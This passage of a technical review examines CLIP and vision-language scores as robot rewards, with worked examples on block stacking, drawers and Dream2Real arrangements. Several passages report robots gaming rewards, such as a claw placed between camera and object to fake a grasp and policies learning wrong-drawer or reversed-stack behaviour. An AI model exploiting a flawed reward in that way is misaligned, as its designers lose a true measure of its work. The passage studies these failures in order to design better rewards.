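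Rewarding failures may be worse than failing to reward successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared a simulated reward that made the first error with one that made the second, and found that the first lowered the final score more. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents also settled on the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in one direction. The experiments used only games and grid worlds, but a robot could similarly settle for quickly building the wrong stack. However, the paper counts any positive reward for a failure as an error, which is too strict for a raw cosine, whose absolute level matters little.

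### Noise, and variation the robot controls

Suppose each image's score also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. The difference between one image of each stack then has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √2, or about 0.0071. With a gap of 0.001 and normally distributed errors, the intended stack scores higher with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.001}{0.0071}\right) \approx 0.56$$

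A single comparison is therefore right only about 56% of the time. Averaging the scores of about 135 images of each stack raises this to 95%. A learning algorithm may train on thousands of attempts, so independent noise slows learning but does not change which policy is best.

Weak and misleading reward signals can cause different failures. *SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes robots that lack a useful signal from robots that earn high rewards without doing the task. When GPT-5 and Gemini models supplied the reward, many failures were of the second kind, with high predicted progress but almost no true success.

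An encoder gives the same image the same score every time, so variation in a CLIP score comes from the scene, which the robot partly controls, rather than from independent noise. Suppose moving the arm out of view adds 0.002. If the robot can do this after building either stack, both scores rise equally and the ranking stays the same. But if only the quicker, swapped stack leaves enough time to withdraw the arm, its final image scores 0.281 and the intended stack's scores 0.280. More attempts then reinforce the wrong ranking.

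The robot also controls distance from the camera. With one fixed camera, a gripper in front of or behind an object can appear to be at the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which people watched a robot hand from one viewpoint and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to have grasped the object.

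A 2025 student project at Stanford University found a similar effect using rewards from Gemma-3, a generative vision-language model that outputs a number when given an image. A simulated arm had to reach a target, and more than 80% of its final positions lay close to the line of sight from the camera through the target. It reached the target in only 7% of attempts. When half of the training environments used a different camera angle, success rose to 41%. The students expected CLIP to have the same weakness but did not test it, and they studied the effect in only one task with few training runs.

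Camera geometry affects CLIP too. From a high camera, a red block behind a blue one looks like a stack. A second camera would help with that error, but it would not help an encoder that confuses red-on-blue with blue-on-red from every angle.

The same project also trained an agent with CLIP in a small grid world, where it had to move a red triangle onto a green square. CLIP scored the goal position highest but gave all other positions about the same score. The agent failed to learn the task, and the weak signal led it to move aimlessly rather than settle on a wrong solution.

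### When training stops short of the maximum

Learning algorithms often do not reach the highest possible return. Many are designed to stay near the initial policy, by means of a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from it. Let $\pi_0(o)$ be the share of attempts that end in outcome *o* before training, *r(o)* the reward for that outcome and λ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under the penalty produces each outcome with the share

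$$\pi(o) = \frac{\pi_0(o)\,e^{r(o)/\lambda}}{\sum_{o'}\pi_0(o')\,e^{r(o')/\lambda}}$$

Training multiplies the ratio of intended to swapped stacks by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where Δ is the score gap. If Δ is small compared with λ, the ratio hardly changes.

Suppose the robot in the invented example gets one reward per attempt, based on the last image. Before training, 10% of attempts end in the intended stack, 10% in the swapped stack and 80% in no stack.

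| Strength of the penalty | Intended | Swapped | No stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| λ = 0.003 | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| λ = 0.001 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |

Both kinds of stack become more common because both score well above the failures they replace. A designer who tracked only the success rate would see it rise from 10% to 50% and might not notice that wrong stacks had more than tripled. With a weaker penalty, the small score gap has more effect and swapped stacks start to become less common. Incomplete training can therefore leave many wrong stacks even where delay and arm posture favour neither state.

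Luo and colleagues found this pattern in a task where a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. After training with Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the share of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

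A repeat of the comparison on a physical arm used 120 trials for each condition. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true signal.

Robometer had looked accurate before training because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, which raised the overall figure and hid the problem.

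This is the most direct evidence from trained robots that a near-tie can lead to wrong behaviour. It does not show how often CLIP would cause such errors, because Robometer scores eight video frames and was trained on robot data. Luo and colleagues fixed the problem in their tasks by scoring each attempt on new images in which the objects not named in the instruction were back in their starting positions. This would not help with "a red block on a blue block", because the instruction names both blocks.

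### What larger encoders improved

Baumli and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home seen from the agent's own viewpoint, to find an object, lift it, or pick it up and place it near another object. Training used only the yes-or-no reward from CLIP. As that reward rose, so did the true reward on goals held out from training, although a gap between the two remained. Within their training budget, Baumli and colleagues never saw the true reward fall while the CLIP reward kept rising.

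The object-placing task is relatively undemanding because "near", like "beside", is symmetric, so swapping the objects can't produce a wrong arrangement that could earn the same reward. The agent can still choose the wrong objects or leave them too far apart, but CLIP is best at recognising objects. The result therefore supports CLIP-style rewards for some placing goals but doesn't show that they work for "on".

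In these experiments, as the encoders grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they achieved a better balance between rewarding only real successes and missing few of them. Agents trained with the larger encoders also earned more true reward.

Rocamonde and colleagues found a much sharper effect of model size. When they trained the humanoid to kneel, it had a 0% success rate with three smaller CLIP models and 100% with the largest. Yet the correlation between the models' scores and human labels improved smoothly with size. A modest improvement in the scores can therefore make the difference between complete failure and complete success, and the scores alone are not enough to locate that threshold.

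Accuracy on left and right barely rose with encoder size, which gives little reason to expect that a still larger encoder would make stacking order learnable, though it might. The humanoid's remaining failures also occurred with the largest model. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that these failures are related to known limits of image-text models, such as weak spatial reasoning. For crossed arms and hands on hips, this fits the argument, because ordinary standing looks similar and is easier to learn. However, these poses involve relations between parts of one body, not between separate objects. Standing on one leg also failed, with 0% success, but they suspect that the simulated robot's round feet make this pose very hard or impossible.

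Subtracting a neutral description did not make any of the three poses succeed. Mild subtraction made little difference, and stronger subtraction made the results worse. Rocamonde and colleagues also used the CLIP reward to choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate. In the block example, this would select the policy that returns 27.63 and builds the wrong stack.

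## Finding the objects first and checking the relation by rule

CLIP is much better at recognising objects than at judging their arrangement, so a designer can use CLIP only to find the objects and then compute the relation from their positions. For example, once the software has located a red block and a blue block, it can compare their coordinates to tell which one is on top. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) describes a robot reward built this way, after the raw CLIP score was tried on the same tasks.

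### The raw score on a pendulum and on blocks

The raw CLIP score worked as a reward for balancing a simulated double pendulum upright. The score for "inverted pendulum" rose as the pendulum neared upright from either side, and the policy trained on it did slightly better than one trained on the oracle reward. Mahmoudieh and colleagues attribute this to chance, and suspect that the oracle reward was better suited to learning from exact positions than from images.

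The same kind of reward failed on all three manipulation tasks: pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one. To find out why, the researchers scored a series of images in which a blue object approaches a yellow one, using the text "yellow object close to a blue object". The score rose along the series but dipped at the last image, where the objects were closest, so a robot that maximised it would stop short of the goal.

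"Close to" is symmetric, so the dip does not come from confusing the roles of the two objects. It is not a general limit of CLIP either, since Baumli and colleagues later used a CLIP reward to train agents to place one object near another. Stacking and placing do depend on roles, but Mahmoudieh and colleagues do not break down what the robot did when it failed, so these failures are not evidence that it built reversed stacks. In their conference slides, they describe the raw score as bad at spatial relationships and good at telling nouns apart.

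### From heatmaps to captions to a reward

Their repair uses CLIP's strength with nouns to produce training data about relations:

1. The designer lists the noun phrases that goals may contain, such as "red block" and "yellow block".
2. For each phrase, the software computes a heatmap of the image regions that raise CLIP's score for it, and takes the hottest pixel as the object's position.
3. Fixed rules compare the positions and produce a caption, such as "red block on the left of yellow block".
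4. A new image-text model learns from these images and captions with CLIP's contrastive loss.
5. While the robot learns, this new model compares the camera image with the goal text and with negative texts. The reward is 1 if the goal text scores highest and 0 otherwise.

The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a general method for tracing a network's output back to parts of its input. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature *k* at image position (*i*, *j*) in CLIP's last convolutional layer, and *y* the score for the phrase. Grad-CAM measures how strongly each feature affects the score on average and uses these averages as weights:

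$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}$$

where *Z* is the number of positions and *H* the heatmap. This layer still has a value for every position, so it can keep the information about arrangement that CLIP largely loses when it pools its features into one vector, as Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues also tried Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector at the time, without further training. It did not recognise the blocks as objects, while the heatmaps for "red block" and "yellow block" peaked on the correct blocks.

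The rules use pixel coordinates, with *x* increasing to the right and *y* upwards.

| Caption | Condition | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| A on the left of B | $x_A < x_B$ | Front |
| A on top of B | $\lvert x_A - x_B\rvert < \varepsilon_1$ and $y_B < y_A < y_B + \varepsilon_2$ | Front |
| A in front of B | $x'_A > x'_B$ | Side, with $x'$ increasing towards the front |
| A close to B | $\lVert p_A - p_B\rVert < \varepsilon$ | Tilted down by 45° |
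| A inside B | The same, with a much smaller ε | Tilted down by 45° |

Here *p* is the pair of coordinates (*x*, *y*). The rule for "inside" is symmetric, although the relation is not. This doesn't matter for a block and a bowl, because the bowl cannot fit into the block. But with two nested cups, the rule would give the same answer for "red cup inside blue cup" and "blue cup inside red cup".

The images for step 3 showed the arm and objects in random positions. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch on these images worked well, so the final reward is still a CLIP-style score but does not need CLIP's own weights. Given accurate captions and a narrow range of scenes, a contrastive model can apparently learn relations well enough to train a robot. When the scenes contain only a few coloured blocks, a training batch will often include the same objects in a different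 arrangement, unlike a batch of web captions. The narrow range probably matters too, because Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's models stayed near chance on varied photographs even with left/right counterparts in the batch.

### Three tasks and an unseen colour

With the new reward, the robot learned pushing, stacking and placing about as well as it did with the oracle reward or with VICE, a method that trains a classifier on images of the finished task. When rewarded instead for reaching unfamiliar situations, the robot learned to push the pucks together but then began to separate them, and it never learned stacking or placing. The curves average three training runs per task.

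The significance of matching the oracle depends on what the oracle checked. Mahmoudieh and colleagues describe the stacking oracle as giving a reward when the yellow block is within a certain horizontal and vertical distance of the red one. Taken literally, the reversed stack also meets this condition. Their code may well check which block is higher, but we can't tell from the description alone whether the robot learned the right order. The placing oracle does require the yellow block to be on the right.

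They then used the new reward to train 18 separate policies, one for each combination of three relations (left, right and on top) and six ordered pairs of red, green and yellow blocks. A single policy learned all 18 goals by imitating 50 recorded attempts from each of these policies. They tested it on 18 new goals, each including a blue block, a colour absent from its training images and texts. The figures are the average number of steps, out of at most 100, that the blocks spent in the goal state, as measured by the oracle.

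| Input to the policy | Training colours | With a blue block | With a blue block, wider range of starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 17.91 | 14.82 | 10.79 |
| Image and number of the most similar training task | 26.71 | 17.20 | 11.74 |
| Image and goal text | 29.89 | 22.41 | 15.69 |

Goal texts helped with the new colour. The policy spent 22.41 steps in the goal state with them, compared with 14.82 without any information about the goal. The second figure is so high because a policy that moves blocks to typical places sometimes meets the goal by accident. The gain of 7.6 steps is well beyond the sampling error of about one step on each figure. But it measures how well the policy generalises and is little evidence about the reward, which was never used to score a blue block in this test.

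The method also applies less widely than the results suggest. The three tasks used a planar setup, which avoids much of the difficulty with depth, and relations that involve depth need extra cameras. The designer has to supply the object names in advance. The rules cover only positions, so the method cannot express an object's orientation or a goal such as a closed door.

### Red on blue, in pixels

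Suppose each block is 40 pixels wide and high in the front camera's image. A block on the table then has its centre at *y* = 20, and a block on top of another has its centre at *y* = 60. With ε₁ = 15 pixels and ε₂ = 50 pixels, the rule for "red block on top of blue block" gives these results.

| Actual scene | "Red block" found at | "Blue block" found at | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on blue | (103, 60) | (100, 20) | True |
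| Blue on red | (100, 20) | (103, 60) | False |
| Side by side | (140, 20) | (100, 20) | False |
| Gripper holds red just above blue | (103, 68) | (100, 20) | True |
| Side by side, hottest pixels near the shared edge | (122, 22) | (118, 20) | True |
| Blue on red, heatmaps exchanged | (103, 60) | (100, 20) | True |

The rule completely separates the intended stack from the reversed one, whereas the additive model gave them the same score. The last three rows are false successes with different causes.

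The hovering block passes because ε₂ allows more height than a stack needs. Lowering ε₂ to 45 would reject this scene, but it would also reject correct stacks whenever a hot pixel lies a little off centre. A check that the gripper is empty, like the one in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, is more reliable.

In the fifth row, the hottest pixel in each heatmap is on the correct block but not at its centre. The rule sets no minimum height difference, so two pixels are enough to make it true. Using the centre of each object's outline instead of the hottest pixel would put the blocks 40 pixels apart and make the rule false.

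No threshold can correct the last row. If the heatmap for "red block" peaks on the blue block and the heatmap for "blue block" peaks on the red one, the rule receives the same coordinates as it would for a correct stack. Both words in "red block" fit something in the scene, so CLIP has to link the colour to the object at this stage too. Mahmoudieh and colleagues report no error rate for their heatmaps.

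In their method, such errors affect the captions directly and the reward only through the model trained on those captions. Occasional random errors may do little harm. If 10% of the captions for correct stacks are wrong, the best guess for such an image is still the right caption. An error that recurs in one kind of scene is more serious because the model learns it. If the gripper often hid the red block and the heatmap highlighted the gripper instead, the model could learn to label a raised gripper above a blue block as a stack.

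Camera geometry can also produce false successes. With a distant camera tilted down by 45°, a block 10 cm higher than the bowl and 10 cm nearer to the camera lies on the same line of sight as the bowl. Its image coordinates meet the rule for "inside" even though the block is in the air.

### Colours and counts, one object at a time

Rewards that score the whole scene at once often fail to detect that the robot has handled the wrong object. *Robometer* (2026) reports that RoboReward, another learned reward model for robots, often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot moved something other than the target bowl. Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in Robometer, whose test for success accepted 89% of the attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of the correct ones.

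Scoring objects separately checks an attribute binding goal more directly. For "a red block and a blue bowl", a detector draws a box around each object, and CLIP compares each cropped box with "red block", "blue block", "red bowl" and "blue bowl". The reward is 1 if the best matches are "red block" for one crop and "blue bowl" for the other. In the additive model, the crop of a blue block scores 1.00 for "blue block" and 0.50 for "red block", whereas the two whole trays tied. An encoder with bag-of-words behaviour is good enough here, because a crop with one object contains no second object whose colour could be confused with the first. ReCLIP, described earlier, also used crops for recognition and rules for relations.

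CLIP can still misread the colour of a cropped object. If it misreads each object's colour 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a swapped tray passes only when CLIP misreads both colours, which happens 0.25% of the time. A tray with a red block and a red bowl passes with a single error, so 5% of the time. Poor lighting could affect both objects at once and push the 0.25% much higher. And if the block lies in the bowl, the crop of the bowl contains both objects, so CLIP could again match the block's colour to the bowl. Cropping along the outline of the bowl's visible surface would help.

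*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) already uses separate checks of this kind to reward a real robot. The robot has to find an object and bring it into a good position in its wrist camera's view. The DINO-X detector and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, locate the target, and the reward depends on where it appears in that view. When the detector proposes several objects, a colour filter chooses between them, which works only if they differ in colour.

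*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a simpler reward that uses the size of the target's outline in the image as a substitute for the distance to the object. Agents trained with outlines reached unfamiliar objects 99% of the time, and nine of eleven training runs on picking up an object exceeded 90% success. Neither reward involves a relation between two objects, so the results support using detections as rewards but are not evidence for the relational rules.

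For a counting goal, the software counts the detected cups within the tray's outline and gives a reward of 1 if there are three. A separate check can test whether they form a row. The weakness is that the detector can miss a cup. Suppose it has an independent 95% chance of finding each cup and never reports a cup that is not there. It then counts three cups in 86% of images that contain three, but also in 17% of images that contain four. If an attempt ends at the first image that passes, a tray with four cups will pass within ten independent images 85% of the time.

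Requiring three consecutive images to agree cuts the rate of mistaking four cups for three to 0.5%, but the check then accepts three real cups on only 63% of tries. However, successive images are rarely independent, and the robot can make an error permanent by putting the fourth cup behind another.

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, counts hidden objects by elimination. A vision-language model checks each step and is prompted to count an interchangeable object as in the container if it is no longer in the gripper or anywhere else in the scene. With six cups in total, the number on the tray is six minus those visible elsewhere or in the gripper. This handles a cup hidden behind another, but it would also count a cup that had rolled off the table.

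### How accurate the detections are

A rule about coordinates needs accurate ones, and depth is the hardest to get. *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (2026) tested six vision-language models both alone, estimating depth directly from the image, and in a pipeline that added the segmentation model SAM3 and separate depth measurement. The pipeline reduced the average median depth error from 192.0 mm to 12.1 mm. In the earlier example, the red block was either on the blue block or 100 mm behind it. That difference in depth is too small to detect with a 192 mm error but easy to detect with a 12 mm error. The pipeline recognised objects about as well as the models alone. For GPT 5.4, recall was 94.1% with the pipeline and 95.9% without it.

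When depth measurements are good, misidentified objects become the main source of error. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that uses eight spatial rules, including "is above", "is left of" and "is between", to work out which objects an instruction refers to. Two pretrained models, OWL-ViT and SAM, find and outline the objects, and the software converts the pixel at the centre of each outline into a position in space. Most errors in this part of the system occurred when the detector assigned an object the wrong class. The robot uses the rules to choose its targets, not as a training reward, but a reward built on the same detections would have the same errors.

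*SkillWeaver* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much perception matters when a model judges success. The system generates robot demonstrations in simulation, and a vision-language model decides which to keep. The paper compares the model's decisions with hand-written success conditions for each task.

| Information given to the judging model | Picking up | Placing | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
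| Images only | 85.7% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Images and simulator data | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

When given only images, the model misjudged almost a quarter of the placing attempts. The simulator data included the spatial relations themselves as well as object positions and contacts, so the second row partly tests whether the model can repeat an answer it was given. The result still suggests that most mistakes came from misreading the images and few from misunderstanding the task. A real robot has no such data and has to estimate the positions.

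False successes can harm a robot's performance more than missed ones. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reports an experiment with a system in which one model issues commands and moves on when a success check passes. Random errors in 10% of the checks did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false successes reduced performance drastically because the system moved on before the robot had finished. Missed successes had a moderate effect at those rates. The errors were independent from one moment to the next, so a later check could soon detect a success that an earlier one had missed. But a detector that misses a cup because of the cup's position will probably keep missing it. The experiment also used policies that had finished training. A policy that is still learning could learn to produce the scenes that cause false successes.

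*Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA* (2026) describes a stricter check for a humanoid robot. After each movement, the system updates the objects' positions, and a step counts as complete only if a relation such as containment or support holds within set thresholds for a set period. The time requirement would rule out a block that only passes through the right position. Designers can also query a vision-language model about conditions that geometry does not cover, but reliable geometric checks took precedence in the reported experiments.

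### Rewards written as code

Writing a new rule by hand for every goal would bring back the manual work that CLIP-style rewards were meant to avoid, so several recent systems have a language model write the rule. In their Iterative Keypoint Reward method, Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025) marked numbered points on the objects in a camera image and had GPT-4o write Python code that calculates where the points should end up. For "a red block on a blue block", such code could set the top of the blue block as the target for the bottom of the red one. The robot learned in a simulated copy of the scene, with rewards for approaching the object, moving its points towards their targets and keeping them there.

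They compared this with code that specifies each object's position and rotation angles, and with rewards people specified. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Task | Person, points | GPT-4o, points | GPT-4o, position and angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a shoe | 94.5% | 77.8% | 35.3% |
| Pushing a shoe | 87.1% | 71.6% | 28.9% |
| Pushing a book | 90.1% | 67.9% | 37.4% |
| Reorienting a book | 84.8% | 85.8% | 26.5% |

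When people specified positions and angles, success was between 85% and 94%, so the robot could learn from such rewards. GPT-4o's difficulty was working out the right numbers, and marked points made this much easier. On a physical arm, success was 70 to 80% with points chosen by people, 60 to 70% with GPT-4o's points and 20 to 30% with its positions and angles. In simulation, the gap between people and GPT-4o averaged about 13 percentage points, which is a rough measure of the errors in generated rewards. The method requires a video scan of every movable object. None of the four tasks tests a swapped relation.

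Code can also contain plain mistakes. *FORGE-Tree* (2025) gives a formula for how far object A is from being on top of object B:

$$\phi = \big[\max(0,\ \delta - d)\big]^2 + \big[\max(0,\ h_{\min} - (z_A - z_B))\big]^2$$

where *d* is the horizontal distance between them, *z* the height, and δ and $h_{\min}$ thresholds. The reward is highest when φ is 0. As printed, the first term penalises a small horizontal distance. With δ = 2 cm and $h_{\min}$ = 4 cm, a perfect stack of 5 cm blocks gives φ = 4, while a red block held 5 cm higher than the blue one and 10 cm to the side gives φ = 0. The term should presumably be *d* − δ, and the error may be only a misprint. A robot trained on the printed version would learn to hold the block in the air beside its target.

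In *ARM-FM*, Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate a sequence of subgoals and the Python functions that check whether the robot has reached each one. On most of the Meta-world arm tasks, robots trained with these rewards succeeded more often than robots rewarded only for finishing the task. They also had several open models generate rewards for 1,000 grid-world tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models did better. One model, Mistral-Small, was better at subgoal sequences than at the checking functions, which would contain a rule for "on". A judge that only reads the code could easily overlook a threshold that is a few pixels too loose.

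An alternative is to learn the basic checks from data and use rules only to combine them. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to recognise simple facts in a simulated robot scene, such as whether the robot has lifted the red box or whether a drawer is open, then used formal rules to combine these facts into tasks. When the task was to hold up the red box for as long as possible, the robot scored 1,538 on average, while the best training recording scored 736. A second network learned the rewards for whole tasks directly from the same recordings. Robots trained on its rewards scored 0 on all three box tasks, although they earned high rewards from the network.

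With the combined checks, the robot also scored 0 on these tasks when it got no reward for partial progress, because it almost never completed a step by chance. The same could happen with a strict rule for "on". The robot needs some reward for approaching and lifting the block, but no more than it gets for finishing.

Rules can be too strict in other ways. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues tried setting the reward to zero whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction did not name. This failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

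Designers can find some of these errors before training. *StructRL* (2026) uses fixed templates to turn instructions into conditions on the simulator's state. For example, "place the chicken in the bowl" becomes a condition that is true when the chicken is in the bowl or rests on it. The designers then test the conditions on 100 recorded demonstrations of each task and discard any that become true too rarely. This test finds rules that miss real successes, but a rule that also accepts the reversed stack would pass.

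Luo and colleagues' method for predicting errors from the initial policy's attempts, mentioned in the previous section, covers that case. It compares the average reward for wrong-object attempts with the average reward for the attempts they could replace. In all nine of their studies, this comparison correctly predicted whether training would make the error more common. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. For a stacking rule, the labelled attempts would have to include some reversed stacks, which a designer can build by hand if the policy never produces any.

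## Scoring imagined arrangements: bowls, rows and triangles

A CLIP score can guide a robot without training it. Software renders images of many possible arrangements and scores each one against the goal text, and the robot then produces the highest-scoring arrangement. *Dream2Real* (Kapelyukh, Ren and colleagues, 2023) works this way, and its results are the strongest evidence that CLIP scores can steer a robot towards a spatial relation. The system has no coordinate rule for "inside" or "in a row", so it relies on CLIP scores to identify these relations.

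### From a scan to a chosen pose

The system works in five steps:

1. A camera on the robot's wrist photographs the scene from many sides. One model outlines the objects, another describes each of them, and GPT-4 merges the descriptions from different views.
2. From an instruction such as "put the apple inside the bowl", GPT-4 works out which object to move, which other objects matter, and what caption would describe the finished scene.
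3. The software builds one 3D model of the object to move and another of the remaining relevant objects. Both are neural radiance fields, networks that learn from photographs to render a scene from new angles. Irrelevant objects do not appear in the renders.
4. The software tries the movable object at every point of a dense grid. It discards poses in which the object would hit something or hang in the air, renders the others from one fixed camera position, and scores them with CLIP.
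5. A smoothing filter lowers isolated high scores, and the robot puts the real object in the pose with the highest remaining score.

### Dividing by a neutral caption

The raw CLIP score favours renders in which the objects are easy to recognise, wherever they lie. The rim of a bowl hides part of an apple inside it, so the raw score can prefer an apple in full view beside the bowl. To counter this, Kapelyukh and colleagues divide by the similarity to a second text, which they call the normalising caption:

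$$q(p) = \frac{\cos\big(f(x_p),\, g(l_{\text{goal}})\big)}{\cos\big(f(x_p),\, g(l_{\text{neutral}})\big)}$$

Here $x_p$ is the render with the object in pose *p*. The goal text might be "an apple inside a bowl" and the normalising caption "an apple and a bowl", which is true of every pose.

The additive model from the first section shows why this helps. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths with which a render shows "apple", "bowl" and "inside". Suppose the goal text is (1, 1, 0.3), because the relation word contributes little, and the neutral text is (1, 1, 0). The length of the image vector cancels, so apart from a constant factor

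$$q \propto \frac{a+b+0.3c}{a+b} = 1 + \frac{0.3c}{a+b}$$

| Render | (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Goal score | Neutral score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in the bowl, half hidden | (0.5, 1, 0.3) | 0.950 | 0.916 | 1.037 |
| Apple beside the bowl, in full view | (1, 1, 0) | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.978 |

The raw score is higher for the apple beside the bowl, while the ratio is higher for the apple inside it. Showing the two objects more clearly raises both the numerator and the denominator, so an arrangement no longer scores higher just because both objects are present.

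A weakness of the formula is that, for a given *c*, the ratio rises as the objects become harder to see. This matters little when the software only moves an apple around a grid, but a robot trained on the ratio might learn to block the camera's view of the bowl. Like the other variants of the reward, the ratio also cannot distinguish between two renders with the same embedding.

### Fruit, cookies and containers

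The first experiment used a cluttered scene of groceries and containers, seen from above. Kapelyukh and colleagues gave five instructions, repeated each seven times, and shuffled and rescanned the objects between repeats. An attempt succeeded if the chosen position lay in the correct region, so the percentages measure how often the system chose a correct goal and exclude grasping errors.

| Version | Apple in bowl | Orange in bowl | Cookies in box | Banana in basket | Apple beside bowl | Mean |
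|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 43% | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| No smoothing | 100% | 100% | 43% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| One camera view | 71% | 57% | 29% | 100% | 14% | 54% |
| No normalising caption | 29% | 71% | 0% | 29% | 71% | 40% |
| DALL-E-Bot | 14% | 0% | 43% | 86% | 29% | 34% |
| Irrelevant objects visible | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 71% | 17% |
| Neutral caption as the goal | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 71% | 17% |
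| Random valid pose | 0% | 14% | 0% | 14% | 57% | 17% |

DALL-E-Bot is an earlier system that generates a picture of the goal and then matches the real objects to the ones in the picture. It often failed because the generated picture had the wrong number of objects. Scoring arrangements of the real objects avoids this problem.

With seven attempts per task, even a result of 100% is compatible with a true success rate of about 60%. The four containment tasks are more informative when combined. The full system succeeded in 24 of 28 attempts, compared with 9 without the normalising caption, 2 with random valid poses, and 1 when CLIP scored the renders against the neutral caption alone. The words "inside a bowl" therefore changed CLIP's ranking, so it was not simply choosing the most ordinary-looking picture of fruit and a bowl.

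This covers "in", which the photograph tests did not, and supports the earlier suggestion that CLIP can score relations that have a typical look.

The "apple beside bowl" task provides almost no evidence that CLIP helps. The full system succeeded in five of seven trials (71%), while random poses succeeded in four. If random poses succeed four times in seven on average, they will succeed at least five times in about 36% of seven-trial experiments. The neutral caption, which does not mention "beside", also scored 71%, as did the version without normalisation. All the measured benefit of the normalising caption in this scene came from the containment tasks.

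Hiding irrelevant objects mattered just as much. With everything visible, the mean fell to 17%, the same as for random poses. An ordinary camera image used to compute a reward also shows irrelevant objects, unless the designer clears the table or masks the image.

### Triangles, crosses and a row of bottles

The second experiment tested shapes made of many objects, a triangle of twelve pool balls and an X of nine. Kapelyukh and colleagues removed a ball at random, and the system had to choose where to put the black ball to complete the shape, trying positions one millimetre apart. They ran five repeats per shape.

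| Version | X | Triangle | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Whole scene visible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No smoothing | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| No normalising caption | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| One camera view | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| DALL-E-Bot | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Random valid pose | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Neutral caption as the goal | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nine successes in ten are clearly better than one in ten, so CLIP recognised the completed shapes. The evidence that the normalising caption helped is weaker here, because a lead at least as large as nine successes to six would occur about 15% of the time even if the caption made no difference. Leaving the whole scene visible did no harm, since there were no irrelevant objects to hide, and Kapelyukh and colleagues suspect that the green table gave CLIP useful context.

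A triangle of twelve balls may be easier to score with CLIP than one block on another. Any ball can go in any position, so swapping two balls leaves the triangle correct. Eleven balls are already in place, so misplacing the last one leaves a gap in the triangle and a stray ball outside it. CLIP could recognise these differences in the overall pattern without assigning roles to objects.

In the third scene, a bottle lay on a table, and the system had to choose a position on a shelf and an upright orientation for it. The three goals were to complete a row of bottles, put the bottle in front of a book and put it near a plant. The software tried 24 orientations at each position, with ten repeats per goal. Random valid poses were rarely upright, so the score had to help choose the orientation as well as the position. The version with one camera view often failed because it misidentified objects.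 Combining descriptions from several views helped prevent this. Kapelyukh and colleagues also ran the shelf tasks on a real robot, after removing poses that the arm could not reach.

The row of bottles resembles "three cups in a row", but it tests only the layout, because the system chooses where to put one given bottle and cannot add another. A reward that keeps rising with the number of bottles would therefore do no harm.

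### Which mistakes can compete

Kapelyukh and colleagues say their system has trouble with left and right. Given "a fork to the left of a knife", it often ends up with the knife to the left of the fork. The software moves only the fork but can put it on either side of the knife, so the swapped arrangement is among the candidates. None of the ten tasks in the experiments specifies left or right.

For other goals, the setup keeps the swapped state out of the competition.

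| Instruction | Is the swapped state a candidate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put the apple inside the bowl | No | The bowl stays where it is and does not fit in the apple |
| Put the red block on the blue block | No | Only the red block moves |
| Put the fork to the left of the knife | Yes | The fork can go on either side |
| Complete the row of bottles | No | The number of bottles is fixed |

With separate blocks on a table, the system should therefore build the right stack even if CLIP gives both orders the same score. Unlike in the example of the bolted block, the order follows the instruction, because GPT-4 sets it when parsing the sentence. If the user asks for the blue block on the red one, GPT-4 makes the blue block the movable object. CLIP then only has to score a stack higher than two separate blocks.

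Colours work in much the same way. The instructions in the first scene mentioned a "blue and white bowl", and the system used its separate object descriptions to identify that bowl before CLIP scored any arrangement. It could still pick the wrong bowl if it misread a colour. But the software cannot change an object's colour or replace one object with another, so it never compares the scores of two trays with swapped colours.

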